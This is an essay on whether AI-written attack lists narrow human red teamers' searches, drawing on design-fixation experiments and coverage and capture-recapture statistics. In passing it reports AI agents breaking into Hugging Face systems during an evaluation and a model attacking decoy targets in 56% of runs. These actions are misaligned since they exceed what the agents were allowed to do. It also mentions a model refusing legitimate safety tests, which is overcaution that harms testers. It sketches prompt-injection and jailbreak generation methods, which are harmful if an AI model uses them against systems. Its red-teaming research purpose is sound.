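# Does showing red teamers AI-generated attack ideas narrow the failures they go on to find?

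## Red teaming, safety cases and AI-written threat lists

Red teaming means trying to make a system fail or misbehave so that its makers can fix the failures. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues, 2026) traces it to military war games, where a red team played the enemy and attacked its own side's plans. Computer security specialists adopted it for simulated break-ins, and companies that build large language models (LLMs, the systems behind chatbots) now use it to look for harmful, biased or insecure behaviour before a release. Testers used to think up most of their attacks themselves, but an AI can now write hundreds in minutes. Reading such a list gives a team more ideas to start with, but it may also lead the team to look in fewer places. Which effect is larger matters because any failure the testers miss will remain in the released product.

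### What red teamers and safety-case reviewers do

A red-teaming exercise usually starts from a threat model, which describes the system, the people who might use or abuse it, the ways it could go wrong and the harm that would follow. CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, uses the example of a bank to show how much the threat model affects the test. The bank gives its testers rope and lockpicks if it is worried about burglars, or personnel files if it is worried about people talking their way in. Testers given lockpicks may report that the vault held without discovering that a clerk could be tricked into opening it.

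In *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025) from Microsoft's red team advise starting with a harm and working backwards to the ways someone could cause it. Their team had tested more than 100 AI products by October 2024. For an assistant that summarises email, the harm might be a user clicking on a malicious link, and the cause might be a scammer's message containing hidden instructions to the assistant. Harm can also occur without an attacker, so the team also plays ordinary users, such as a person in distress who asks a chatbot for advice.

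Some of this could go into a benchmark, a fixed set of scored test questions. Bullwinkel and colleagues distinguish red teaming from benchmarking because benchmarks measure harms that are already defined, and new model abilities can create unfamiliar ones. When models became more persuasive, for example, the team connected one to speech software to see whether it could run a scam from start to finish. Google's *Progress Report* (2026) similarly describes red teaming as a way to uncover unexpected risks "that standard evaluations might miss", and says the company's content red team completed more than 350 exercises in 2025.

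Alvarado Garcia and colleagues interviewed 22 practitioners who build or reuse collections of attack prompts, and 20 of them described red teaming as exploring a vast space of possible inputs. One pointed out that this space contains every combination of text anyone could type, so no team could test all of it. A red team's findings are therefore always a sample that depends on where the team chose to look.

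A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Railways and offshore oil platforms used them long before AI developers did. Its authors list the hazards, claim for each one that it cannot arise or that some safeguard contains it, and attach tests as evidence. A reviewer checks whether the tests support the claims. The reviewer must also ask which hazards are missing, which is harder because nothing in the document points to them.

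AI developers publish documents of roughly this kind. Google, for example, released a report with Gemini 3 on how it had tested the model against a set of danger thresholds and why it judged the model safe to deploy. Google DeepMind drew its scenarios for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse from public literature, case studies, expert surveys and the judgement of its own experts. It calls the resulting estimates of harm highly uncertain. A reviewer who accepts those scenarios as the full set can judge only how well the company dealt with them.

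Two recent cases show why both jobs put so much weight on failures that nobody has thought of. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, in The Next Web, described a gap that Anthropic had disclosed in a risk report. Roughly 50,000 people working through outside vendors could use its models without the filters, because a setting meant only for internal use switched off both the blocking and the logging. A tester could have spent a year writing clever prompts against those filters without finding the setting.

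The other case is from OpenAI, whose AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, during a cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company then built a test for that behaviour, with decoy targets that a model might attack instead of doing its assigned task. GPT-5.6 Sol, with its production safeguards off, went for the decoys in 56% of runs. So a failure can be very frequent under the right test and still go unnoticed until somebody thinks of that test.

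### How an AI comes to supply the ideas

A threat list is a list of possible attacks, hazards or failure types that people receive before or during their search. People wrote such lists before AI did. OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024) describes how the company's staff set the first priorities for testing, and how the instructions to outside testers may include them. AI can now write these lists, and the lists can be longer.

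One way to produce an AI-written threat list is to have a model fill in a taxonomy. *PersonaTeaming* (Deng, Jha and colleagues, 2026) describes two earlier systems, RainbowTeaming and RainbowPlus, in which a model writes attacks for the cells of a grid. One axis lists categories of risk, such as inciting discrimination, and the other lists styles of attack, such as misspelling. Ten risks and ten styles give a hundred cells, but none for a risk missing from the first axis. One practitioner whom Alvarado Garcia and colleagues interviewed used a simpler version. He prompted a model with specific risk categories because this covered more topics than human writing alone, but he also kept the human-written prompts because he found them more nuanced.

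Another way is to start from a seed prompt, an existing attack or harmful request, and have a model rewrite it many times. PyRIT, the open-source tool that Microsoft's red team built for its own use, can do this. Google does it for the AI agent in its Chrome browser, with security researchers writing a diverse set of attacks and LLMs expanding on them. Deng and colleagues add a persona, a short description of an imagined person, and the model rewrites the seed as that person might put it. In all of these cases, how much the rewrites differ from their seeds has to be measured.

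A model can also suggest ideas when asked. Deng and colleagues built an interface in which a tester who feels stuck can ask for suggestions on how to change a prompt, and they tried it out with 11 industry practitioners. In 2024, OpenAI was using one model to brainstorm attack goals, which a separate model then learned to achieve.

A further step beyond that separate model is an attacker that needs no list. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes a model that learned to attack by playing against a range of defending models, with a reward each time it caused a real failure. An early version found a class of attack that OpenAI calls novel and that worked on the older GPT-5.1 more than 95% of the time. Such output becomes a threat list once someone gives it to a human tester.

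### How common this is in 2026

AI-written attacks are now a routine part of testing at the largest laboratories. OpenAI says it built GPT-Red because human red teaming takes too long to design and run, and yields too few examples to train on. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (OpenAI, 2026) reports how Astra, released in September 2026, performed on a fixed set of jailbreaks (prompts meant to get round a model's refusals) written by attacker models such as GPT-Red. Half of them came from an attacker that had not been used to produce Astra's training data, so that the model wasn't tested only on the kind of attack it had practised on. OpenAI also continued to use human testers, inside and outside the company. Bullwinkel and colleagues report that Microsoft's team used PyRIT to move from fully manual probing to red teaming with automated support, and they insist that people stay involved.

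Anthropic has also gone a long way towards automation. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes an agent that holds hundreds of probing conversations in parallel and found 7 of 10 behaviours that researchers had planted in test models. In the company's broader behavioural audit, people supply the ideas and a model does the probing. *Automated Behavioral Audit*, a set of third-party notes on the method, reports that an investigator model runs 2,300 sessions from about 1,150 handwritten scenarios. Because people aren't working from a machine's list, the audit avoids the risk that AI-generated ideas will narrow the search, at least on the human side.

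Smaller teams can get the same kind of help from ready-made tools. CSET evaluated 23 red-teaming resources and related tools. Eighteen could run tests against a target directly, and five could only assist the tester, for instance by generating prompts. Many more of the tools use an AI to attack the target than let a person take part in the run.

This evidence shows that AI models write many attacks, but there is much less on how often human testers read them before starting to search. Reading them first could narrow testers' thinking, whereas attacks that go straight from one model to another don't influence testers. The laboratories describe both their automated and human testing but say little about what passes between the two.

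### Four things a person may be shown

"Seeing an AI's ideas" can mean several different experiences, and there is no reason to expect them all to have the same effect.

A worked example is a complete attack or a fully described failure. The tester sees the wording, the pretext and the technique together, and can copy any of them, perhaps without meaning to. Rewritten seed prompts are worked examples.

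An abstract category is only a name or a short definition, such as "privacy leak" or "social engineering". Testers given one know what sort of thing to look for but must invent the attacks themselves. The categories can still limit the search, because someone had to choose them. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues contrast a practitioner who fixed 22 categories before testing began with one who gathered real conversations first and then sorted them into six types of risk. They argue that fixing categories in advance keeps the work systematic but may miss unexpected harms, while sorting afterwards can catch those harms but makes the judgements more subjective.

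When a machine flags a location, it marks a line of code, a step in a safety case or one transcript out of thousands, and a person decides whether there is a real fault. The person may leave the unmarked places unread, which is a greater danger here than copying an idea.

A suggestion on request differs from the others mainly in its timing. It may also be a worked example or a category, but the tester sees it only after starting work and asking for it. By then, the tester has thought of some ideas without the AI and knows roughly where those ideas have run out.

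Real tools mix these forms. A grid has categories along its axes and worked examples in its cells, and a review assistant may flag a paragraph and suggest what might be wrong with it. An experiment on one form is weak evidence about another, so interpreting any result requires knowing exactly what people saw and when.

### The worry, stated as an argument

The concern about AI-written threat lists rests on four premises.

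1. AI-written lists cover only part of the failures a system has, and their entries cluster together.
2. People who see a list search nearer to it, or search less beyond it, than they would have done without it.
3. What holds for designers, who have been the subjects of many of the relevant experiments, also holds for people hunting faults.
4. The failures that go unfound outside the list outweigh the ones that the list helps people to find.

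If all four premises are true, a team does better without the list, or at least without seeing it first. No published controlled trial appears to have tested the whole argument by giving an AI-written list to some red teamers but not others and counting the failures each group found. The evidence comes from separate studies of designers, auditors, code reviewers and others, and any one premise could be false even if the others are true.

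An AI-written list may be incomplete but still broader than anything the team would have written, in which case staying close to it would widen the search. A list's length also doesn't determine how varied it is, since many entries can be variations on one idea. Some gaps have causes that readers of the list cannot see. A developer of one red-teaming agent told Help Net Security (*AI red teaming agents change how LLMs get tested*) that the underlying model sometimes refuses to create legitimate tests on sensitive subjects because it misclassifies the tester's intent as harmful.

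Showing testers a list of attack ideas could narrow their search in two ways. They might be drawn to the listed ideas and produce variations on them, or they might work through the list, feel finished and stop. Either would leave other attacks untried, but the remedies would differ. Testers might also do neither, and instead treat the listed ideas as already covered and look elsewhere.

Findings about designers may not apply to people looking for faults. A designer in an experiment typically has to produce something new and gets no feedback on whether it works, whereas a red teamer sends an attack and sees at once whether it succeeded. A string of failures might lead the tester to abandon the list quickly, while one early success might keep them on it much longer. Safety-case reviewers are closer to designers in this respect, because reading a written argument gives them no such feedback.

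Showing a team the AI's list might be worthwhile even if it narrows what they find. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a team working alone would find 20 failures, 12 that are on the AI's list and 8 that are not. With the list, it finds 18 of the listed failures and 5 of the others. It finds over a third fewer unlisted failures, but 23 failures in total instead of 20. The net effect may be different for a whole team than for one tester, because ten people who each find more failures may all be finding the same ones. Whether the list is worth using also depends on what the three missed failures were. If one of them was the contractor setting that turned off the filters, finding six more jailbreaks would not make up for missing it.

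## What it means for a search to narrow, and how to measure it

A search narrows when people who see a threat list search a smaller part of the space of possible failures than they would have searched without it, on the same system and in the same number of hours. A team's search may narrow even if the team finds more failures with the list, such as 23 instead of 20. Because narrowing is a comparison, a single exercise can't show it. If nearly all of a red team's findings concern privacy, the team may have followed a list that was heavy on privacy, or it may consist of privacy lawyers who would have found the same things without the list.

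An experimenter can't observe how testers who read a list would have searched without it, so the list has to go to some people chosen at random and be kept from others. The same people could test two similar systems, but they would have to test the first without the list, since they couldn't forget it afterward, and the list's effect would then be mixed up with the effect of practice. Reading a long list might also take an hour. If that hour is added to the testing time, the group with the list has longer to think about the system. If it comes out of the testing time, some of the loss may be due to having less time to test.

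Findings are also only a proxy for where people looked. A tester can spend a morning on a part of the system that turns out to be sound and find nothing, while another finds six failures by trying variations of one trick. Logs of attempted attacks would record both searches. Most of the measures below work on attempts as well as findings, though reviewers of a safety case usually leave no log of what they considered and dismissed.

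### Individual and pooled coverage

Individual coverage is the range of distinct failures that one person finds. Pooled coverage is the range that a whole team finds, counting duplicates once. A developer mostly cares about pooled coverage, since a failure that three testers report still needs only one fix.

A list can raise one of the two and lower the other. The table shows an example, with invented numbers, of three testers and an AI-written list of five real failures. An off-list finding is a real failure that is not on the list, whether or not the tester saw the list.

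| | Without the list | With the list |
|---|---|---|
| Failures each tester finds | 6 | 8 |
| Reports in total | 18 | 24 |
| Distinct failures | 14 | 11 |
| Distinct failures on the list | 4 | 5 |
| Distinct off-list findings | 10 | 6 |

Suppose that without the list, each of three testers finds two of the five listed failures and four others, and that with it, each finds all five and three others. Each tester then finds two more failures, but the team finds three fewer distinct ones. It gains the one listed failure it had missed and loses four off-list ones. Three of those four are lost because the testers make fewer off-list reports (nine instead of 12), and the fourth because more of those reports are duplicates (three instead of two).

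Someone who looked only at individual tallies or report counts would keep the list. Attack success rate, the usual metric in automated red teaming, is even less helpful. It is the number of successful attacks divided by the number attempted, and Deng and colleagues use it as their main measure of potency in the PersonaTeaming study. A tester who finds one trick that works and repeats it a hundred times will score close to 100%. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) proposes reporting union coverage, the share of test prompts that at least one variant of an attack can break, alongside the best single variant's share. The same method could compare the combined coverage of a group of testers with that of its best member. Coverage needs a known total to divide by, though, which a red team looking for unknown failures doesn't have. An experimenter can supply one by planting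 known faults in the system, called seeded faults, and counting how many the testers miss.

In the toy case, the developer could also keep the list from the testers and have somebody else check its five entries, an option the table leaves out. This would find 15 failures, the testers' 14 plus the one listed failure they missed, which is more than in either column. Showing the list therefore finds three fewer failures than having no list, and four fewer than having the list but holding it back. Comparing only the two columns counts a failure in favor of showing the list that the list would have supplied anyway.

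Measuring pooled coverage takes more participants, because a team of three supplies one data point rather than three. Researchers can reduce the number needed by having people work alone and grouping them into teams afterwards. Deng, Brucks and Toubia (2026), in *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models*, compared product ideas from people and from LLMs, and drew 100 random groups of ten from their 99 human participants. Briand, El-Emam and colleagues (2001), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content*, did much the same with software inspectors, but warned that groups with members in common are not statistically independent. Grouping people afterwards also can't show what happens when testers talk to each other.

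### Fixation, variety and originality

Design fixation is staying close to an example or familiar idea when asked for new ones, often without noticing. Wadinambiarachchi, Kelly and colleagues (2024), in *The Effects of Generative AI on Design Fixation and Divergent Thinking*, who had people sketch avatars for a chatbot, took from design research three measures that carry over fairly directly to attacks. One of them measures copying:

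fixation score = example features repeated ÷ features in the example

The example avatar had 14 features, so a sketch with seven of them scores 0.5. For an attack, the features might be the pretext, the persona the attacker adopts, the language, the technique and the intended harm. An attack that keeps the pretext and the technique but changes the rest would score 2/5.

Some of that resemblance is not copying, since people who never saw the example would have used some of the same features, so the score is hard to interpret without a comparison group that saw no example. The score also depends on which example the scorer uses. Wadinambiarachchi and colleagues describe people whose fixation moved from the original example to the AI's own images, which a score against the original would miss. With a threat list of 300 attacks, the score could instead overstate copying. A scorer would presumably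 compare each new attack with the most similar entry, and a longer list is more likely to contain something that resembles any given attack.

Variety measures how much ground one person covers. Two raters who did not know which sketches came from which group sorted all 277 of them into 83 clusters of similar designs, and the researchers then computed:

variety = (clusters the person reached − 1) ÷ (all clusters − 1)

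The subtraction gives a score of 0 to someone whose ideas all fall in one cluster. A tester whose findings fall in 5 of 21 clusters scores 4/20, or 0.2. People who produce more ideas tend to reach more clusters, so a list that only speeds testers up can still raise their variety. A study should therefore report variety both with and without an adjustment for the number of ideas, as Wadinambiarachchi and colleagues did. The denominator counts only clusters that come from the participants' own ideas, so a region that everybody missed doesn't lower anyone's score.

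Originality measures how far one person's ideas differ from other people's:

originality = 1 − (other people with an idea in the same cluster ÷ all other people)

If each distinct failure in the toy case is its own cluster, the listed failures score 0 in the team that saw the list, because both of the other testers found them too, while a failure that only one tester found scores 1. Originality is therefore the closest of the three measures to pooled coverage, and a fall in it is an early sign that testers are duplicating one another. But the score is relative to the pool, so a tester who departs from the list in an ordinary way will look highly original if the rest of the group followed it closely. An attack may also be rare because it doesn't work. This matters more for red teaming than for avatars, because only confirmed failures should count in red teaming.

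### Taxonomy coverage and severity

Another approach is to fix a set of categories and count how many the findings cover. Deng, Brucks and Toubia sorted ideas for fitness products along three dimensions, with 28 categories in all and 810 possible combinations. They counted the categories and combinations covered, and averaged the number of dimensions on which a pair of ideas differs. For attacks, the dimensions could be the harm, the technique and the point of entry. Two attacks that aim at the same harm through different techniques and points of entry would then cover five categories and two combinations, and would differ on two dimensions.

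Counting broad categories can hide narrowing, because a set of ideas quickly covers most of them. In one comparison of two ways of prompting an LLM, both sets of ideas covered 27 of the 28 categories, but one contained 164 combinations and the other 208.

The same researchers also separated two sources of variety that a threat list might affect differently. They compared people's first ideas to see whether people start in different places, and counted how many new categories each person added from one idea to the next to see whether that person kept exploring. If every tester begins with the top entry of a shared list, their first attempts will be similar even if their later ones differ. If the list instead keeps testers close to where they began, they will reach new categories more slowly. Both patterns are narrowing, but shuffling the list for each tester would probably only make their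 first attempts more varied.

A taxonomy used for scoring can have the same gaps as one used to generate attacks. If the scorer's taxonomy and the AI's list derive from the same policy document, testers who work through the list will automatically reach nearly full coverage. A finding that fits no category, such as Anthropic's contractor setting, might add nothing to the score. It is safer to build the categories afterwards from everything both groups found, using raters who don't know which group found what. Even then, a category with one finding counts the same toward coverage as one that has been searched thoroughly.

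Any count also depends on what the scorer treats as one failure. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) grouped short text items by the words they share, and at the finest setting nearly every item formed its own group, so the supply of new groups looked unlimited. In the inspections that Briand and colleagues analysed, one defect could show up in several places and inspectors could describe it differently, so two people merged the duplicates. Red teamers would face the same problem with jailbreaks, since two cover stories for the same request could count as one failure or two. If a single patch would fix both, there is a good case for counting them as one, but testers often can't know that at the time.

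Weighting failures by severity answers the objection that they are not equally important. Each failure is worth points according to the harm it could do, and a team's score is the total for the failures it found. Suppose an ordinary failure in the toy case is worth 1 point and a severe one 10. If the only severe failure is the listed one that the team without the list missed, the team with the list wins by 20 points to 14. If it is one of the off-list failures that only the team without the list found, that team wins by 23 to 11. Because one judgement about one failure can reverse the result, a study should also publish the unweighted count. Reading the AI's list may also influence what raters consider serious, so ideally they should not see it.

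The most severe failures may also be among the rarest, so tests are likely to record few of them. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) calculated how much a test of a given size can show, assuming its trials are roughly independent. Kaur audited eight evaluation suites and found that current benchmarks were large enough for frequent kinds of harm but several orders of magnitude too small for rare, catastrophic ones. An experiment on threat lists would have the same limit, because a few dozen testers will seldom hit a one-in-a-million failure with or without a list.

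### Embedding spread and the Vendi score

Sorting findings by hand is slow, so a common shortcut is to use an embedding, which turns a text into a list of numbers. Texts with similar meanings should get similar numbers, so the average similarity between pairs of findings indicates how spread out they are. PersonaTeaming uses embedding distances to measure how far a rewritten attack has moved from its seed, which amounts to an automatic fixation score.

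Embeddings are also affected by wording. In an example from Deng, Brucks and Toubia, two people both suggested eating more fruit every day, but they worded it differently and their ideas had a similarity of only 0.37 (identical texts score 1). An LLM's ideas for a smart kettlebell and a smart jump rope scored 0.71, largely because both descriptions mentioned sensors, tracking and an app. When the researchers compared people with an LLM on both kinds of measure, the embedding measures ranked them the same way but showed a gap two to three times as large.

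For threat lists, measuring narrowing by how similar the text is could show narrowing that hasn't happened. Testers who have just read a few hundred AI-written attacks may pick up the phrasing, and their own attacks will then look more alike even if they probe different weaknesses. The measure can also miss real narrowing, as when a tester puts one attack in ten different stories and seems to have ten ideas.

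The Vendi score condenses all the pairwise similarities into an effective number of distinct items. The researcher puts the similarities in a square table, with 1s on the diagonal, and divides every entry by the number of items. The table's eigenvalues, λ, then add up to 1, and

Vendi score = exp(−Σ λ ln λ)

Ten findings score 1 if they are identical and 10 if they have nothing in common. For two items with similarity s, the eigenvalues are (1 + s)/2 and (1 − s)/2. With the similarities above, the two fruit suggestions count as 1.86 items and the two pieces of equipment as 1.51. The equipment should score higher than the fruit, but the score can only be as accurate as the similarities used to compute it.

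It also penalises repetition. Ten unrelated failures score 10, but if testers report one of them another ten times, the score falls to about 5.3, even though the team has still found the same ten failures. Researchers should remove duplicates first if they want to measure coverage, but leave them in if they want to measure how testers divide their effort.

### Estimating what nobody has found

Everything so far describes what people found or tried, whereas a developer deciding whether to stop testing wants to know how much is left. Biologists have a similar problem with animals that they can't count directly. *Estimating Absolute Web Crawl Coverage From Longitudinal Set Intersections* (2026) traces their classic solution, capture-recapture, to work by Petersen in 1896 and Lincoln in 1930. A biologist catches n1 fish, marks them and puts them back. A later catch of n2 fish contains m marked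 ones. If the fish have mixed, the marked share of this catch, m/n2, should be about the same as the marked share of the whole lake, n1/N, and so

N = n1 × n2 / m

For failures, two testers take the place of the two catches, and m is the number of failures that both found. *Evaluating Capture-recapture Models with Two Inspectors* (El-Emam and Laitenberger, 1999) gives an estimate of the number that neither found, assuming the two people work independently. It is the number that only the first found times the number that only the second found, divided by the number that both found. Suppose each tester finds 20 failures, with 8 in common. Each has found 12 that the other missed, so an estimated 12 × 12 / 8 = 18 failures remain unfound. Together the testers have found 32 distinct failures, so the estimated total is 50, the same as 20 × 20 / 8.

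*Doubly Robust Machine Learning for Population Size Estimation with Missing Covariates* (2026) lists four assumptions behind the formula. The population must not change between the two catches, every member must be equally easy to catch, the catches must be independent, and members must be matched across catches without error. Red teaming can violate all four. A developer may patch the model halfway through, some failures are much easier to find than others, and two testers may describe one failure so differently that it looks like two. Giving both testers the same list of attack ideas also makes their catches less independent.

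### How a shared list breaks the estimate

Suppose the same two testers now read the same threat list first, again find 20 failures each, and have 16 in common. The formula gives 20 × 20 / 16 = 25 failures in all. Together they have found 24, so an estimated 1 remains. The system hasn't changed, so if it really has 50 failures, 26 remain unfound. That is more than before, even though the estimate has dropped from 18 to 1.

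This can happen even if the testers never talk to or copy each other. If the list names 15 of the 50 failures, both testers find all 15, and each independently finds 5 of the other 35, they will have an average of 5 × 5 / 35, or about 0.7, of those other failures in common by chance. The expected overlap is therefore just under 16. The formula fails because the list makes the same failures easy for both testers to find.

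The wrong estimate also has a narrower confidence interval than the right one. Chapman's version of the formula, (n1 + 1)(n2 + 1)/(m + 1) − 1, corrects a bias in small samples, and El-Emam and Laitenberger judged it the best of six models for two inspectors in their simulations. *What Prediction Markets Can See* (2026), which used it to compare two automated searches of prediction markets, explains how to compute a margin of error. For the two testers, this method gives an estimated total of 48 failures without the list (95% interval about 31 to 65) and 25 with it (about 23 to 27). A manager could easily mistake the narrower interval for better evidence. That paper treats its own estimate as a diagnostic rather than a population total, because its two searches tended to flag the same markets.

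An early attempt to measure the web gives some idea of how large such errors can be. In 1998 Lawrence and Giles estimated its size from the overlap between search engines, and noted that their figure was a lower bound because engines tend to index the same pages. A later reanalysis allowed for some pages being easier to find than others and put the total at roughly 2.5 times theirs.

Giving testers different lists makes the estimate too high instead. If two testers work from lists with nothing in common, they might share only 4 of their 20 findings each. The estimate then rises to 100 failures with 64 unfound, whereas a system with 50 failures would have only 14 left. With no overlap at all, the basic formula divides by zero. Chapman's version still gives a result, but an untrustworthy one. For two testers with 20 findings each and none in common, it gives 440. *Context Engineering* (2026),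 a practitioner's account of working with AI, applies Chapman's version to two review passes with 0 and 12 findings and gets 12, the number already found.

It is unclear how much giving red teamers separate lists makes their searches differ. Regnell, Runeson and Thelin had inspectors read requirements documents from three assigned perspectives and found no significant difference in which defects the perspectives covered. If red teamers follow their lists only loosely, the upward error may be small, but so may the benefit of giving them different lists.

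One repair is to apply the formula only to findings that are not on the list. In the imagined case, each tester has 5 of those, with an expected overlap of 0.7, and 5 × 5 / 0.7 gives about 35, the correct number. Briand and colleagues describe earlier simulations in which a similar step, grouping defects by difficulty, improved the estimates. With real testers, however, the overlap would be a whole number. One shared finding would give an estimate of 25, two would give 12 or 13, and none would give no estimate, so the method needs far more off-list findings than a small team is likely to have. It also fails if the list leads both testers towards the same unlisted failures that resemble its entries.

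### Rare findings: Chao1 and Good-Turing

With more than two testers, or a long series of attacks, there are estimators that work from the rarest findings. The intuition is that if many failures have turned up exactly once, there are probably others that have not turned up at all. Chao1 uses f1, the number of failures seen once, and f2, the number seen twice:

estimated total = failures found + f1² / (2 × f2)

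By the Good-Turing estimate, the chance that the next observation will be something new is about f1/n, where n is the number of observations. Alan Turing developed the estimate while working on the Enigma code, and I. J. Good published it in 1953, according to *Confidence Intervals Using Turing's Estimator* (2025).

Chao1 and Good-Turing can both be applied to the three testers in the toy case. Suppose that without the list, 10 of the 14 failures turned up once and 4 turned up twice. Chao1 then estimates a total of 14 + 100/8 = 26.5 failures, and Good-Turing gives a 10/18, or 56%, chance that the next report will be new. Suppose that with the list, 3 failures turned up once, 3 twice and 5 three times. The estimated total falls to 11 + 9/6 = 12.5, and the chance that the next report will be new falls to 3/24, or 12.5%. The team therefore appears nearly finished with the list, even though it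 has found three fewer failures. These figures are rough because one tester's reports are not independent draws.

Based on the Good-Turing figure, most of the three testers' reports will probably be repeats if they carry on in the same way with the same list. The figure applies only to this way of searching, so a low chance of finding something new could mean either that the system has few undiscovered failures left or that the testers keep looking in the same place. Bringing in a tester who has never seen the list would help to tell which.

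### Experience in software, and what AI red teams use

Briand and colleagues date the first use of these methods in software engineering to 1972, when Mills planted artificial faults in a program and used the share that testers found to estimate how many real ones they had missed. If testers find 8 of 10 seeded faults, they have presumably found about 80% of the real ones. Critics replied that seeded faults are much easier to find than natural ones, which makes the estimate too optimistic. If the seeded faults also resemble entries on a threat list, testers who have the list will find nearly all of them and seem to have missed very little. An experiment on narrowing therefore needs seeded faults both on and off the list, with separate results for each.

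In 1973 Basin replaced the planted defects with a second tester, and by the early 1990s researchers were using capture-recapture for inspections, in which several people read a document to find defects. Briand and colleagues tested the method on inspections of requirements documents by professionals at NASA, where they knew the true number of defects. The estimates were generally too low. Their standard for an estimator was a typical error within 20% and no extreme outliers, and none met it with fewer than four inspectors. With three, the most usable estimator underestimated the number of defects by a median of 27%. These inspectors had worked alone and without a shared list of defects, so a small red team that has read a shared list should expect less accurate estimates.

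Briand and colleagues also say that inspectors stop being independent when they collaborate, which increases the number of defects they find in common, or when they specialise, which reduces it. Shared and separate lists produce the same two errors. Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam, in *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, likewise concluded that software work does not fully meet the method's assumptions, so the method underestimates the remaining faults. A 2004 review by Ahrefors, Thelin and colleagues, *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research*, found plenty of theory and evaluation but a lack of experience in applying the method.

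The estimators have done better in automated testing. A fuzzer is a program that feeds software many generated inputs to see what breaks. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) treated each input as an animal and each behaviour it triggered as a species, and tested estimators from ecology on six open-source programs over 8.2 months of fuzzing in total. They were reasonably accurate, even though the fuzzer favours inputs that resemble its earlier successes. When a fuzzer finds no errors, the Good-Turing estimate gives an upper limit on the chance that the next input will expose one (*Assurances in Software Testing*, 2018). That limit applies only to inputs from the same fuzzer, and a human attacker may choose quite different ones. Unlike a fuzzer, three testers with a few dozen findings between them do not produce enough data for the statistics to work.

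No published exercise appears to have used capture-recapture to estimate what an AI red team missed, but some papers use related methods. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) adapts Good-Turing to estimate how often machine-learning systems in use will encounter conditions that their data barely covered. *Helpful to a Fault* (2026) plots how the probability that an attacker has succeeded rises with the number of strategies tried, and uses the area under that curve to compare how early the successes come. A similar curve of distinct failures over time would be useful in a study of threat lists. Testers who read a list may well have found more failures than other testers after an hour but fewer after a week, and a study that stopped after an hour would miss the reversal.

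Kaur's analysis suggests another test of a search: whether its results would differ between a safe system and an unsafe one. Kaur argues that this ability to discriminate, rather than the rate of successful attacks, determines how strong a result is as evidence. A search that stays close to a list will find nothing on a safe system or on one whose faults all lie off the list. When such a search finds nothing, the result should therefore change a reviewer's opinion much less than the number of attacks tried might suggest.

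## Design fixation: how examples shape what people invent

Since 1991, psychologists and engineers have tested in experiments whether seeing an example makes people's own ideas resemble it. Participants invented cups, toys and imaginary animals rather than attacks. The experiments are still relevant to the worry about threat lists because they compare people who saw an example with people who didn't, on the same task and with the same amount of time.

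### Jansson and Smith's experiments

David Jansson and Steven Smith introduced the term design fixation in 1991. They asked engineering students, each working alone, to design a simple product, such as a bicycle rack for a car, a measuring cup for blind cooks, or a disposable coffee cup that wouldn't spill. All the students received a written brief, and some also received a drawing of one possible design. A later paper, *Design fixation*, explains that the experimenters passed the drawing off as a sample of the format they wanted, so the students had no obvious reason to copy its content.

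Jansson and Smith counted how many designs each person produced and how many of those shared particular features with the drawing. For the bicycle rack, they looked for racks on top of the car, suction cups, and railings for the tyres. For the coffee cup, they looked for straws, mouthpieces and leaks, which were all faults because the cup was supposed to be spill-proof and the brief had ruled out straws and mouthpieces.

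Students who saw a drawing produced about as many designs as those who didn't, but their designs were closer to the drawing. *Constraining effects of examples in a creative generation task* (Smith, Ward and Schumacher, 1993) reports that students copied even unsuitable features and features that the instructions had forbidden. People who saw an example measuring cup with no overflow device also tended to leave one out of their own designs. If threat lists work in the same way, testers may overlook the kinds of attack that the lists omit.

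Working engineers also fixated. 导图社区's *Design fixation* (2023), an outline of the 1991 paper, lists 13 of them, all from the structural design department of a company in Fort Worth, Texas. The student groups were also small, with 15 in the control group and 16 in the example group for the measuring cup. Groups this small can show that a large effect exists, but they can't measure it precisely.

### Whether copying is just sensible reuse

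Engineers reuse parts of earlier designs all the time, and a roof rack that resembles another may simply be a good roof rack. The objection is even stronger for red teaming, because a competent tester will take a trick that worked on one chatbot and try it on the next. Smith and colleagues accept the general point and call learning from experience one of the most important human adaptive traits.

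The flawed drawings help to answer this objection. A sketch with a copied roof mounting doesn't show whether the designer chose it on its merits or out of habit. But a designer who had checked the coffee cup against the brief would have dropped the straw, so at least some of the copying happened without that check. The flawed features don't show what share of the good features were copied just as thoughtlessly, and it could be small.

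A red-teaming experiment could use the same method by including in the threat list a technique that cannot work on the target, such as hiding instructions in an image when the system accepts only text. Testers who kept trying images after reading that entry would be fixated, whereas testers who reused a technique that does work might just be using good judgement.

### Toys, imaginary creatures and instructions to be different

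The students might also have copied because they thought the experimenters wanted them to. Smith and colleagues tested this in the last of three experiments with psychology students. The students had 20 minutes to draw as many new toys, or creatures for an Earth-like planet, as they could. Some first looked at three examples for 90 seconds and handed them back. The example toys all involved a ball, vigorous exercise and electronics, and the example creatures all had four legs, antennae and a tail.

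The table shows the average share of these three features that appeared in the students' own ideas, which is in effect a fixation score.

| Experiment and task | No examples | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1: toys | 22% | 35% |
| 1: creatures | 11% | 24% |
| 2: toys, straight after the examples | 21% | 31% |
| 2: toys, 23 minutes later | 16% | 32% |
| 2: creatures, straight after the examples | 19% | 42% |
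| 2: creatures, 23 minutes later | 10% | 26% |
| 3: creatures, no special instruction | 16% | 25% |
| 3: creatures, told to be different from the examples | 16% | 33% |
| 3: creatures, told to be similar to the examples | 16% | 44% |

In the first experiment, with 94 students, both groups drew about three ideas per task. Students who had seen examples drew ideas that resembled them more, by about 0.6 of a standard deviation for toys and 0.7 for creatures, which psychologists would usually call medium to large differences. But toys from students who had seen no examples already had 22% of the features, compared with 35% in the other group, so the examples account for little more than a third of the 35%.

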